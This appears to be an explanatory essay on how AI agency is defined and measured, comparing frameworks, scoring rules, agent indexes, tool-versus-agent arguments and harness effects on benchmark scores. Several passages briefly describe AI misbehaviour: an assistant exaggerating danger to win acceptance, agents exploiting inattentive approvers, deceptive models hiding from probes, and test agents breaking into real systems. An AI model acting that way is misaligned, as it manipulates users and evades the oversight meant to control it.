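Dung's rule orders three of the six pairs. Claude ranks above both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo. The rule doesn't rank Claude or Waymo above the other because Waymo has more autonomy and efficacy, but Claude can do more kinds of tasks.

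Such ties, in which neither system leads on every dimension, become more likely as dimensions are added. If two systems' values were unrelated and never equal, the chance that one of them led on every dimension would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8 with four dimensions and 1/16 with five. In practice the chance is probably higher, because a more capable system is likely to do better on several dimensions at once.

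### Turning a profile into one score

A profile is enough for many purposes, but a ranking requires an order for every pair of systems, and a legal threshold for overall agency requires a single number. For example, an evaluator might score two systems from 0 to 1 on each property. System X scores 0.9 for underspecification, 0.1 for directness, 0.9 for goal-directedness and 0.9 for planning. It could be a very capable agent that needs approval for almost everything it does. System Y scores 0.6 on all four.

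| Rule | System X | System Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.60 | X |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.60 | Y |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | Y |
| Dung's comparison | No single score | No single score | Neither |

With the arithmetic mean of the four values, a high value on one property makes up for a low value on another. Raising a system's directness by 0.1 always adds 0.025 to its score, whatever its other values are. This fits the claim that each property adds some agency by itself, but it does not reflect the claim that the properties add more in combination.

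The geometric mean multiplies the four values and takes the fourth root. For X this gives

(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9)^(1/4) ≈ 0.52.

The effect of each property now depends on the others. Doubling X's directness to 0.2 raises its score to 0.62, which puts it ahead of Y. This is closer to "particularly in combination", but a single zero makes the score zero, so a system with only three of the properties would have no agency.

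With the minimum, the score equals the lowest of the four properties, and raising the others does not change it. This suits someone who believes that one effective restriction, such as requiring a person to approve every action, is enough to contain a system whatever else it can do.

One of Dung's examples counts against using the minimum as a general account of agency. People with locked-in syndrome can communicate with their eyes but otherwise can't move. Dung considers them agents with high values on every dimension except efficacy, but the minimum would give them almost no agency. The geometric mean would also give them a very low score if their efficacy were close enough to zero. A low score might still be useful to a regulator who only wants to know what an AI system could do without supervision.

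A compromise between these rules doesn't settle the ranking either. Averaging the arithmetic and geometric means gives 0.61 for X and 0.60 for Y, but Y moves ahead if the arithmetic mean gets less than about 45% of the weight. Even the arithmetic mean alone puts Y first if directness gets more than 37.5% of the weight and the other three properties share the rest equally. More accurate measurements of X and Y would not show which weights are right.

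The rules also differ in how much a measurement error changes the result. If X's directness was measured as 0.1 but is really 0.05, correcting the error lowers the arithmetic mean only from 0.70 to 0.69, but lowers the geometric mean from 0.52 to 0.44. An evaluator who uses the geometric mean therefore needs especially precise measurements of the properties that a system barely has.

All these calculations assume that the numbers have a meaningful scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't average their levels, which only rank systems. Averaging them would give Waymo 3.5 and Claude 3.25. But suppose the step from mastering related tasks (level 2) to working in several different domains (level 3) were three times as large as the other steps. Claude's generality would then count as 5 instead of 3, and its average would rise to 3.75, above Waymo's.

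Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine two ratings into one for efficacy: how much a system can change its environment, and whether that environment is simulated, one it can affect only through people, or physical. A system that can only observe gets 0 in any environment. Otherwise, each step up on either rating adds one level, so a system with limited control over a physical environment gets the same 3 as one with comprehensive control over a simulation. As with a geometric mean, nothing can make up for an inability to act, but above that point a higher level on one rating can make up for a lower level on the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present this as a starting point and say that the weights may need adjusting.

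### Other lists of dimensions

A score also depends on which properties it includes. Shavit and colleagues (2023) proposed four: goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) compares their list with Chan and colleagues' and then proposes a list of five. The table shows roughly which parts of each list correspond to Chan and colleagues' properties.

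| List | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung | Part of autonomy | Efficacy | Goal-directedness | Planning | Intentionality |
| Shavit and colleagues | Part of adaptability | Independent execution | No close match | Goal complexity | Environmental complexity |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Part of autonomy | Autonomy and efficacy | No close match | Goal complexity | Generality |
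| Bent | Part of autonomy | Autonomy and environmental interaction | Part of goal-directed behaviour | Goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence | Learning and adaptation |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as combining freedom from step-by-step guidance with freedom from oversight. Chan and colleagues separate the two, so they can describe a system that chooses its own method but needs approval to act. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of efficacy includes influence through people. They rate ChatGPT-3.5 higher on efficacy than AlphaGo because it can influence people's thinking and decisions, although it can't act in the physical world without them. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, that influence would have very little directness.

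Goal complexity is also different from goal-directedness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale rises from pursuing one goal fairly directly to balancing many subgoals and, at the top, generating new ones. A thermostat's behavior might fit its simple objective almost perfectly, while the behavior of an agent managing a large project might fit its complicated objective only loosely. The thermostat would then be more goal-directed but have a less complex goal.

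Bent grades a system only if it has a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursues goals through several planned steps, and keeps track of the state of its environment. Simple chatbots do not meet these requirements. Recommenders are borderline, and qualify only if they remember their users, clearly pursue a goal and have a meaningful effect.

Unlike Chan and colleagues, Bent requires goals to adapt to the environment instead of being fixed optimisation targets. A chess engine's goal is always to win, so Chan and colleagues would rate it as highly goal-directed, but it would seem to fail Bent's requirement. Dung uses a chess engine as an example of minimal goal-directedness. Researchers can therefore agree about how a system behaves and still give it very different ratings.

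Temporal coherence, another of Bent's dimensions, is the ability to operate consistently over time by keeping and updating memories. Separating it from planning helps to describe a system such as a vacuum-cleaning robot. Bent rates the robot intermediate for temporal coherence because it stores maps and its cleaning history, but gives it the lowest level for goal-directed behaviour because it has a single objective and simple strategies. The robot is weakest in learning, since experience doesn't improve its performance.

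Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, collect existing tests and sort them under these five dimensions. For environmental interaction, they include a measure of how efficiently an agent finds its way to a target:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ).

N is the number of attempts. Sᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that succeeds in half its attempts, each time taking a path twice as long as the shortest one, scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

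Another measure, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives an agent 1 point for using a tool optimally, −1 for misusing one and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. Over ten opportunities, an agent that uses a tool optimally six times, misuses one twice and ignores a better one twice scores (6 − 2 − 1)/10 = 0.3.

Both numbers are useful measures of skill, but an agent could score perfectly on both in a simulation without affecting anything outside it. An evaluator who entered these scores under environmental interaction in an agency profile would be rating competence instead.

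### Measuring agency apart from intelligence

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, a short proposal by Boddy and Joseph (2025), criticises agent benchmarks for mixing up agency with intelligence. Their examples include tests of task length and *Vending-Bench*, the vending-machine simulation. They propose measuring three dimensions instead. *Preference rigidity* is how consistent a system's preferences are across tasks. *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds without continuous oversight, making reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking. *Goal persistence* is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approaches fail.

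Boddy and Joseph would read these properties from a model's activations instead of its behaviour. They would also use the activations to adjust the model's agency, in five steps:

1. Run the model on multi-step scenarios that illustrate one of the dimensions.
2. Train one probe to read the dimension from the model's activations and another to find a direction v in which to shift them.
3. Choose the layers of the model where this shift has the largest effect on separate test tasks.
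4. While the model is working, replace its activations h in those layers with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the shift.
5. Adjust α until the reading reaches a target between −1 and 1.

Boddy and Joseph call the resulting controls "agency sliders". One advantage would be that activations might be harder for a deceptive model to hide than answers are to change. But they only hypothesise that the method would work, and say it still needs testing on different agents and tasks. Choosing layers by their effect on behaviour at least addresses a problem with ordinary probes, which can detect information that a model doesn't use.

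The four properties also don't fully separate agency from intelligence. Making *reasonable* assumptions and finding new strategies after a failure both take skill, so a more capable model could score higher without being more inclined to act alone. And activations can't show everything that matters for agency. Two copies of a model could have identical activations up to the moment they request a payment, even if only one needs a person's approval.

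Boddy and Joseph want to use these measurements for regulation. They suggest mandatory tests before release, limits for particular industries, insurance premiums that depend on a system's agency, and a ceiling on agency for all developers. An overall ceiling would need a rule for combining the three dimensions, but they don't give one. Industry limits could instead be set separately for each dimension. They suggest that an agent running critical infrastructure could have low preference rigidity and independence but high goal persistence, so that it keeps working reliably.

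### How the AI Agent Index chose its systems

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used Chan and colleagues' four properties as criteria for *The AI Agent Index*, a public database of the technical and safety features of 67 agentic systems as of 31 December 2024. They looked for systems that had a combination of the properties "to some significant degree". For long-term planning, they required a system to construct plans and carry them out, so long-range prediction alone would not have been enough.

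Casper and colleagues compared systems with ChatGPT-4o, which could hold open-ended conversations and search the web, instead of giving each property a number. They excluded systems without a "meaningfully higher degree of agency" than ChatGPT-4o, including Talkdesk and IBM WatsonX. This comparison requires an overall judgement, because a system could exceed ChatGPT-4o on one property and fall below it on another. They also excluded tools that only proposed solutions to requests on a code repository, because these could not do a diverse range of tasks. At their discretion, they included some systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3.

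*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the newest edition, includes 30 of 95 candidates: 12 chat applications with agentic tools, 5 browser-based agents and 13 systems for automating business work. It replaces the four properties with autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality, drawing on both Chan and colleagues and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.

A system had to meet all four agency criteria. This rule works like taking the minimum of the four scores, because a very high score on one criterion can't make up for failing another. Of systems X and Y from the earlier example, only Y would qualify if the pass mark were 0.5 on every property, and only X would qualify if the index instead required an average of 0.65.

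Staufer and colleagues turned some of the criteria into simple checks. For goal complexity, an agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and accept a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. For environmental interaction, it had to be able to choose its tools and change things on a computer. These checks are easy to apply but undemanding. An agent could make three searches in a row without planning, and an agent with permission to change a file may still need someone to approve the change. Staufer and colleagues also relied on public information and did not test the agents' behaviour experimentally.

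The systems that met the criteria still differed widely. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page places browser agents at levels 4 and 5 on a five-level scale of autonomy, and business agents, once deployed, at levels 3 to 5.

The selection criteria changed between editions, so the drop from 67 systems to 30 is not evidence that agents became rarer. The new edition also required either substantial public interest or a prominent developer, such as one worth at least $1 billion. It excluded agents that could only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, but included Claude Code because it can do general tasks by writing code. In the first edition, 50 of the 67 systems specialised in software engineering or operating computers.

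## How agentic systems differ from tools directed step by step

A language model can be part of a tool in one product and part of an agentic system in another. The two differ in who chooses the steps, who carries them out and who checks them. This difference is easiest to see between products that use the same model for the same task.

### One fault, five arrangements

Suppose a calendar program shows some meetings an hour late, and a programmer wants to use a language model to fix it. The work could go in at least five ways:

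1. **Completing lines.** The programmer finds the faulty file and starts typing a correction. The model suggests how each line might end.
2. **Answering questions.** The programmer describes the symptom and pastes in some code. The model replies that the program probably ignores the change to summer time, and writes a correction for the programmer to copy.
3. **Running a fixed sequence.** A script asks the model which file is probably at fault, asks it to rewrite that file, runs the tests and puts the new version into use if they pass.
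4. **Acting with approval.** The model chooses each step, such as opening a file or running a command, and the software carries it out once the programmer agrees.
5. **Acting alone.** The model works in the same way but needs no approval, and reports back when it has finished.

| Arrangement | Who picks the next step | Who carries it out | Who or what catches errors | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
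| Completing lines | Programmer | Programmer | Programmer | |
| Answering questions | Programmer | Programmer | Programmer | More underspecification |
| Fixed sequence | The script's author, in advance | Script | Tests | More directness |
| Acting with approval | Model | Software, after approval | Programmer, model and tests | More underspecification and planning, less directness |
| Acting alone | Model | Software | Model and tests, then the programmer at the end | More directness |

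Agency doesn't rise steadily down the table. The script can change the live program with nobody watching, while the agent that needs approval can't change anything without it. But the script always follows the same steps. If the fault is in a settings file that the script never opens, it will rewrite the wrong file and stop when the tests fail. An agent could read the failed test and look elsewhere for the fault.

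The last column omits goal-directedness because the arrangement doesn't determine it. A model in a loop has more chances to persist after a failure, but whether it does depends on the model. Only directness has to change between the last two rows, since the model, its instructions and its tools can stay the same.

### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, would call the script a *workflow* and the last two arrangements *agents*. In a workflow, code written in advance determines the path through the model calls and tools. In an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic calls both kinds "agentic systems", a broader use of the term than Chan and colleagues' idea of considerable agency would suggest.

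Some workflows leave part of the path to the model. In *routing*, a model sorts each request into a category and the code sends it down the matching branch. With three branches, there are only three paths, so a programmer can test them all. An agent that picks one of five tools at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, possible sequences of tools. In the pattern Anthropic calls *orchestrator-workers*, a central model decides how to divide the task and passes the parts to other models. Anthropic classes this as a workflow, although the code fixes only the overall pattern.

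Anthropic advises developers to choose the simplest design that works, which may be a single call to a model. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Agents cost more and their errors can compound, so developers often set a maximum number of steps. Anthropic adds that automated tests can show whether code works, but human review is still important for checking that it suits the wider system. When an agent acts alone, people do that review at the end, when there may be much more to read.

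Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, still draws this distinction, contrasting predefined code paths with agents that control their own decisions. Other companies draw the line elsewhere. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's 2026 definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". That definition might include a script that repairs the calendar unattended and exclude an agent that has to wait for approval at every step. In *Building effective agents*, a blog post about Anthropic's guide, Willison complains that people who use the word "agent" tend to assume everyone shares their definition.

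This confusion can affect how people work with agents. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what an agent could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Others hesitated to send a prompt because they didn't know how much the agent might do in response.

### Five roles for the user

The workflow distinction depends on who chose the steps. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang's 2025 scale for the Knight First Amendment Institute instead has five levels of autonomy, which they define as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without user involvement.

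| Level and user's role | Who leads | When the agent involves the user | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | User | When the user calls on it, or to offer a suggestion | Direct all the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Often, as they divide the work | Edit the plan or take over any part |
| 3. Consultant | Agent | When it needs expertise or preferences | Comment, pause it or request changes |
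| 4. Approver | Agent | When it is stuck, needs a password or plans a consequential action | Approve or reject |
| 5. Observer | Agent | Never | Read the logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The agent's model, tools and computer stay the same while the user's role changes. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code while the user does the research. A user who is a collaborator might do the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent. If the user is a consultant, the agent asks what the report should look like. If the user is an approver, the agent decides on a short bulleted document and asks only for confirmation. If the user is an observer, the agent produces the whole report without asking anything.

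Feng and colleagues would treat the coding agent that needs approval for every step as having low autonomy, even though its user does nothing but approve. It does not belong at level 4, where the agent involves the user only for certain actions. The unattended script would be close to level 5, although its author chose all its steps. This is consistent with their definitions, because they separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their example, an agent that runs constantly in the background but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

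Scales like this are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to help organisations sort their agents by risk, and traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. It also mentions the levels of driving automation, which have shaped regulation.

Feng and colleagues want third parties to issue *autonomy certificates* that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. To find an agent's level, they propose an *assisted evaluation*:

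1. Set a success rate that the agent has to reach.
2. Run the agent on the tasks with no help. If it reaches the rate, it is at level 5.
3. If it doesn't, let a user approve and reject actions, as at level 4, and run it again.
4. Keep adding involvement, one level at a time, until the agent reaches the rate.

This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which depends on its ability, while their definition concerns how much user involvement its developers have designed in. Suppose the required success rate is 80%, and an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks alone and 85% with approvals, which puts it at level 4. If a better model raises its success rate alone to 82%, it moves to level 5, even if the product still asks for approval as before. Feng and colleagues argue that needed help and designed involvement can vary independently, so a certificate would need to report them separately.

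### The argument for building only tools

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for AI tools over AI agents. He criticised the institute, a charity that worked on the risks of advanced AI, for assuming that such an AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user free to reject it.

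In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences and other options that scored well. Programmers can choose to build the tool as long as they can separate the calculation from what the system does with the result. He thought the tool should be the default picture of advanced AI, because almost all existing software could run as one.

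One objection was that a tool might have to act to collect data. Karnofsky replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend what else to collect, or take a few actions that people had judged safe in advance. People could drop particular reviews once experience showed they were unnecessary. Another objection was that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone that reckless would probably ignore safety research too, so security measures were needed to stop them.

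Eliezer Yudkowsky's response for the charity, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, reclassifies Karnofsky's proposal as a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Karnofsky had already argued against this comparison. He understood the charity's oracles as systems with their own goals that people keep confined, whereas his tool would have no goals and so no reason to deceive anyone.

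Later systems support only part of Karnofsky's case. Developers can still separate a proposal from its execution, since the software around a model can display a command instead of running it. But a language model doesn't usually score a list of options against a stated parameter. When it explains a command, it generates more text, which may not match how it arrived at the command, so the user doesn't get the transparent view of the calculation that Karnofsky expected. He also expected caution to discourage most developers from building agents, but large companies now sell them to the public. His idea of dropping reviews with experience has proved realistic, at least for Claude Code, whose more experienced users approve actions automatically more often.

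### Why agents might win

In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen responded to the proposal by arguing that people will prefer agents because agents are more useful and perform better.

The economic argument for agentic systems is that as models get faster, people become the slowest part of the process, and their approval takes up a larger share of the time. Suppose a repair takes 10 minutes: 2 for the model's work and 8 for a programmer to read and approve its steps. Doubling the model's speed would reduce the total only to 9 minutes, while removing the approvals would reduce it to 2.

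Human involvement may also stop improving the result. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a human plays with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents can outperform tools. An agent can choose only to communicate, so it can do anything a tool can do, and sometimes acting will help. The proof assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has learned when acting is unhelpful. It concerns only performance, so it doesn't contradict Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer.

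Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to compute and which data to learn from. Such choices often improve results. But they affect nothing outside the system, so they are a reason to let it choose its own method, but not to remove human approval. In the calendar example, the most useful freedom is probably running the tests, which the model can do on an isolated copy of the program. A programmer could allow that and still approve every change to the live version.

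Gwern's economic prediction has held up fairly well, judging by action tools' growing share of downloads and experienced users' reliance on automatic approval. But tools directed step by step haven't disappeared. Anthropic still considers a single model call enough for many applications, and a human appeared to be involved in most of the tool calls it sampled. Gwern expected regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the change, which makes the prediction hard to refute at any particular date.

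### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) took a position between these two. He described advanced AI as a growing collection of services that perform tasks, including developing new services. Agents are one class of product, and progress doesn't depend on them. Language translation was his example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. He argued that a single general AI agent would offer no compelling advantage over such services, and that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions.

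Coding agents partly fit Drexler's argument. Each performs a requested task and then stops. Users of Claude Code have also kept most decisions about what to build and left most decisions about how to build it to the model, which is roughly the division between strategic and practical decisions that the argument implies.

However, giving a system a bounded task doesn't necessarily limit the means it uses. The agents that broke into real organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests, which were bounded tasks. Drexler warned that the services model brought "ample risks" and listed the conditions for avoiding unplanned agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

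### Tools that steer their users

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a tool, but Gwern points out that route planners are made for people to act on their output. When many drivers do, the traffic changes. Suppose a side street takes 10 minutes when empty and one more minute for every 50 cars, while the main road always takes 30. If 1,500 drivers ask for a route at once and the app sends them all down the side street, the trip takes 40 minutes. The app largely determined where the cars went, even though each driver was free to refuse.

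In terms of the five arrangements, the app picks the next step and the driver carries it out. To find out how much the driver's choice matters, researchers could randomize which of two nearly equal routes the app lists first. If 95% of drivers take the first route listed, their approval has little effect on which route they take. As with the persuasive chatbot, a low directness score would hide most of the app's influence.

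An assistant's incentive to exaggerate also depends on its objective. Drexler distinguishes advice optimised for results from advice optimised for results *on condition that* the person follows it. Suppose an assistant can recommend a thorough repair, which saves 10 hours of work if the programmer accepts it, or a quick one, which saves 6. Programmers accept the thorough repair 30% of the time and the quick one 90% of the time. An assistant that maximises the hours actually saved will recommend the quick repair, because its expected saving is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 hours, compared with 0.3 × 10 = 3 for the thorough one. If it could raise acceptance of the thorough repair to 80% by exaggerating the danger, the expected saving would rise to 8 hours, so it has an incentive to exaggerate. An assistant that maximises the hours saved *if the programmer accepts* will recommend the thorough repair and gains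 nothing by exaggerating. Drexler warns that competition may still favour systems with unduly appealing messages.

A product can switch to a different kind of objective without looking different. According to Gwern, YouTube used to recommend videos with a system that predicted what a user would watch next, then replaced it with one trained by reinforcement learning. The user still sees a list of suggestions and clicks on one. An evaluator who checked only whether the user makes the final choice would miss the change in goal-directedness and planning.

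### Approval as a formality

If a user approves every action without reading it, an agent that needs approval effectively acts alone. Feng and colleagues call this "rubber stamping" and worry that an agent with goals contrary to its user's could exploit it by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They also compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that can do so only after a simple approval. A safety test that measures only what agents can do unaided would rate the second as safer, although the risks are similar.

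These levels describe how developers designed the agent, so they don't reflect how much attention its user pays. An agent stays at level 4 whether its user studies each request or clicks "yes" without reading it. Even an inattentive user limits the agent somewhat, though, because it can't do anything that needs approval while the user is asleep.

The reviewer may also not be human, because Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. A coding agent could therefore be at level 1, with another agent directing every action, and still change a live program without any person involved. It would have low autonomy from its user but high directness of impact, and its level would not be evidence of human control.

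### Systems that never start a task

A coding agent can work alone for hours and then do nothing until someone gives it another task. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) argues that existing measures overlook this dependence on instructions. METR's time horizon, for example, measures how much a system can do once told to act, not whether it would act without being told.

The scale rates a system from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including goal formation, creativity and social behaviour. At level 1, the system only responds to explicit triggers. At level 2 it follows rules or schedules, at level 3 it adapts to its context, and at level 4 it initiates actions based on its own internal state. Level 5 requires a system to set and revise its own goals, and no system reached it. Each dimension gets one rating for *Active* periods, when the system is working on something a user started,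 and another for *Ambient* periods, when no user is engaged with it.

A system has to pass the *Idle-Gap Test* to reach level 4 in the Ambient ratings. The evaluator removes every prompt, schedule and outside event that could trigger activity, then checks whether the system still acts. A system that does nothing can get at most a 3, however well it works during a task.

| System | Type | Active average | Ambient average |
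|---|---|---|---|
| Airi | Companion | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | Task agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | Task agent | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | Task agent | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | Assistant | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | Assistant | 1.57 | 0.86 |

There is good reason to be very cautious about these numbers. Samuel Presgraves, an independent researcher, devised the scale, did all the ratings alone and developed Airi, the system with the highest scores. He observed Airi for about eleven months but rated the others provisionally from documentation and other public evidence. Presgraves discloses all of this and warns that the averages assume equal gaps between levels, which nobody has established.

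Airi's lead also depends on a disputed interpretation of its timer, which would normally count as a schedule. Presgraves argues that the timer only gives Airi time to compute, while Airi's internal state determines what it does with that time. He accepts that someone who rejected this argument would limit the affected Ambient ratings to 2. If that limit applied to all six dimensions on which Airi scored 4, its Ambient average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14, not far above Hermes's.

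The task agents do nothing between tasks except what a schedule dictates. This finding is less surprising, and it doesn't depend on Airi. The agents still aren't tools, because once someone starts a task, the model chooses the steps that follow, and many of those can be consequential. None of Chan and colleagues' four properties depends on who starts a task, although Dung's account of autonomy partly does.

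Self-initiation may also be easy to add. A developer could set a timer to run a coding agent every hour with the instruction to look through the project and do whatever seems useful. Nobody could predict the result from the timer alone, so the agent might count as self-directed under Presgraves's distinction, even though the model would be no better at choosing or carrying out a repair. But nobody would have asked for the particular repair, whereas a person who requests each task at least knows that work is under way and what it is for.

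## How the boundary, the setting and the observer change the result

If an hourly timer triggers a coding agent, the agent starts its own work only if the timer counts as part of the agent. Evaluators must likewise decide what counts as part of the system when they measure any of Chan and colleagues' four properties. The result can also depend on whether the system is in a test or in ordinary use, and on who is judging it.

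### Model, scaffold or deployment

A measurement of agency can cover a model, a model with its scaffold, or a whole deployment, which includes the system's permissions and the people who use and supervise it. The choice matters most for directness of impact, which depends on the scaffold and human approval as well as the model. Long-term planning can also depend on the scaffold, for example if the scaffold stores the agent's to-do list.

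ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

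With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table shows the scores, in percent, at each reasoning-effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
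| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The two headline scores come from different rows, but the gap is still about 36 points when both harnesses use maximum effort. The harness also changes how much reasoning seems to matter. Scores vary by 45 points with the Standard harness and by about 3 with the Provider Adapter, partly because its scores are near 100% and have little room to rise.

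OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its claim that these settings matter a great deal.

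The scaffold added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra, on different sets of games. An evaluator therefore can't subtract a fixed amount for it and credit the rest to the model.

Comparisons between models can be badly misleading if the harnesses differ. Press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the news site had made this comparison itself. With the Standard harness for both models, the gap is 55 points instead of 92.

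ARC Prize now reports a Standard harness score, to compare models through the same minimal interface, and a Provider Adapter score, to show how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Someone choosing a finished product mostly needs the Provider Adapter score. Neither score describes a deployment, because nobody can approve or stop a move in these games and the moves change nothing outside them.

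In a third arrangement, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code. It wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that modelled patrols' movements. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The task would have been less underspecified if an evaluator had supplied the maze solver, because Astra would not have had to work out that part of the method itself.

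### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can judge a system's agency at all without first choosing a *reference frame*. They start from an account in which a system has agency if it is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Each of these conditions requires a choice:

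- The observer has to decide where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary of a system that learns by reinforcement could include its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and the optimal policy can depend on which.
- The observer has to decide what counts as the source of an action. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not the source of its own fall. In harder cases, Kenton and colleagues' test can find an agent with one plausible set of variables and none with another. (MEG also depends on the chosen variables.)
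- The observer needs a way to exclude trivial goals. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C fits the goal of setting it to 20°C. Counting only goals that are useful for predicting behaviour might exclude this one, but that rule is also a choice.
- The observer has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A fixed policy produces different actions in different situations, but the policy itself never changes.

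Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They offer a philosophical argument without a formal proof and leave open how to choose a frame.

Calling the choice of frame arbitrary seems too strong, because the purpose of a measurement usually rules out most frames. If a hospital wants to know whether an AI system can change a prescription without a doctor, the doctor has to be outside the boundary. With the doctor inside it, the combined system could change prescriptions, but the hospital wouldn't learn whether the AI system can do so alone. More than one boundary can be reasonable at once. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that an organised group can be made up of agents and also be capable of agency itself.

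A quantity can depend on the frame of reference and still be measurable. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and both speeds are correct. Physics has a rule for converting one speed into the other, but nobody has a comparable rule for agency, so Astra's score with one harness can't be calculated from its score with the other.

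Researchers can still measure a system within a stated frame and test the effect of changing one thing. They can also check whether a ranking holds in several frames. Astra scored higher than Sol both with the Standard harness and when the harness preserved each model's reasoning, although the second comparison mixes two sets of games. These results therefore support the claim that Astra is better at these games much more strongly than any claim about how much better it is.

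### Tests and ordinary use

A test shows what a system can do under an evaluator's conditions, while usage records show what people ask and allow it to do. A shop's agent might handle 95% of refunds correctly in a test, but if the shop requires approval for every refund, its records will show very little directness. This is one reason the short turns in Anthropic's usage records are compatible with time horizons of many hours.

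People also choose which tasks to give an agent. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. Its success rate is 67.5% on a test with equal numbers of each. If its users give it nine easy tasks for every hard one, its success rate in use will be 89.5%. Someone who compared the two figures without knowing the mix of tasks might conclude that the test result was too low.

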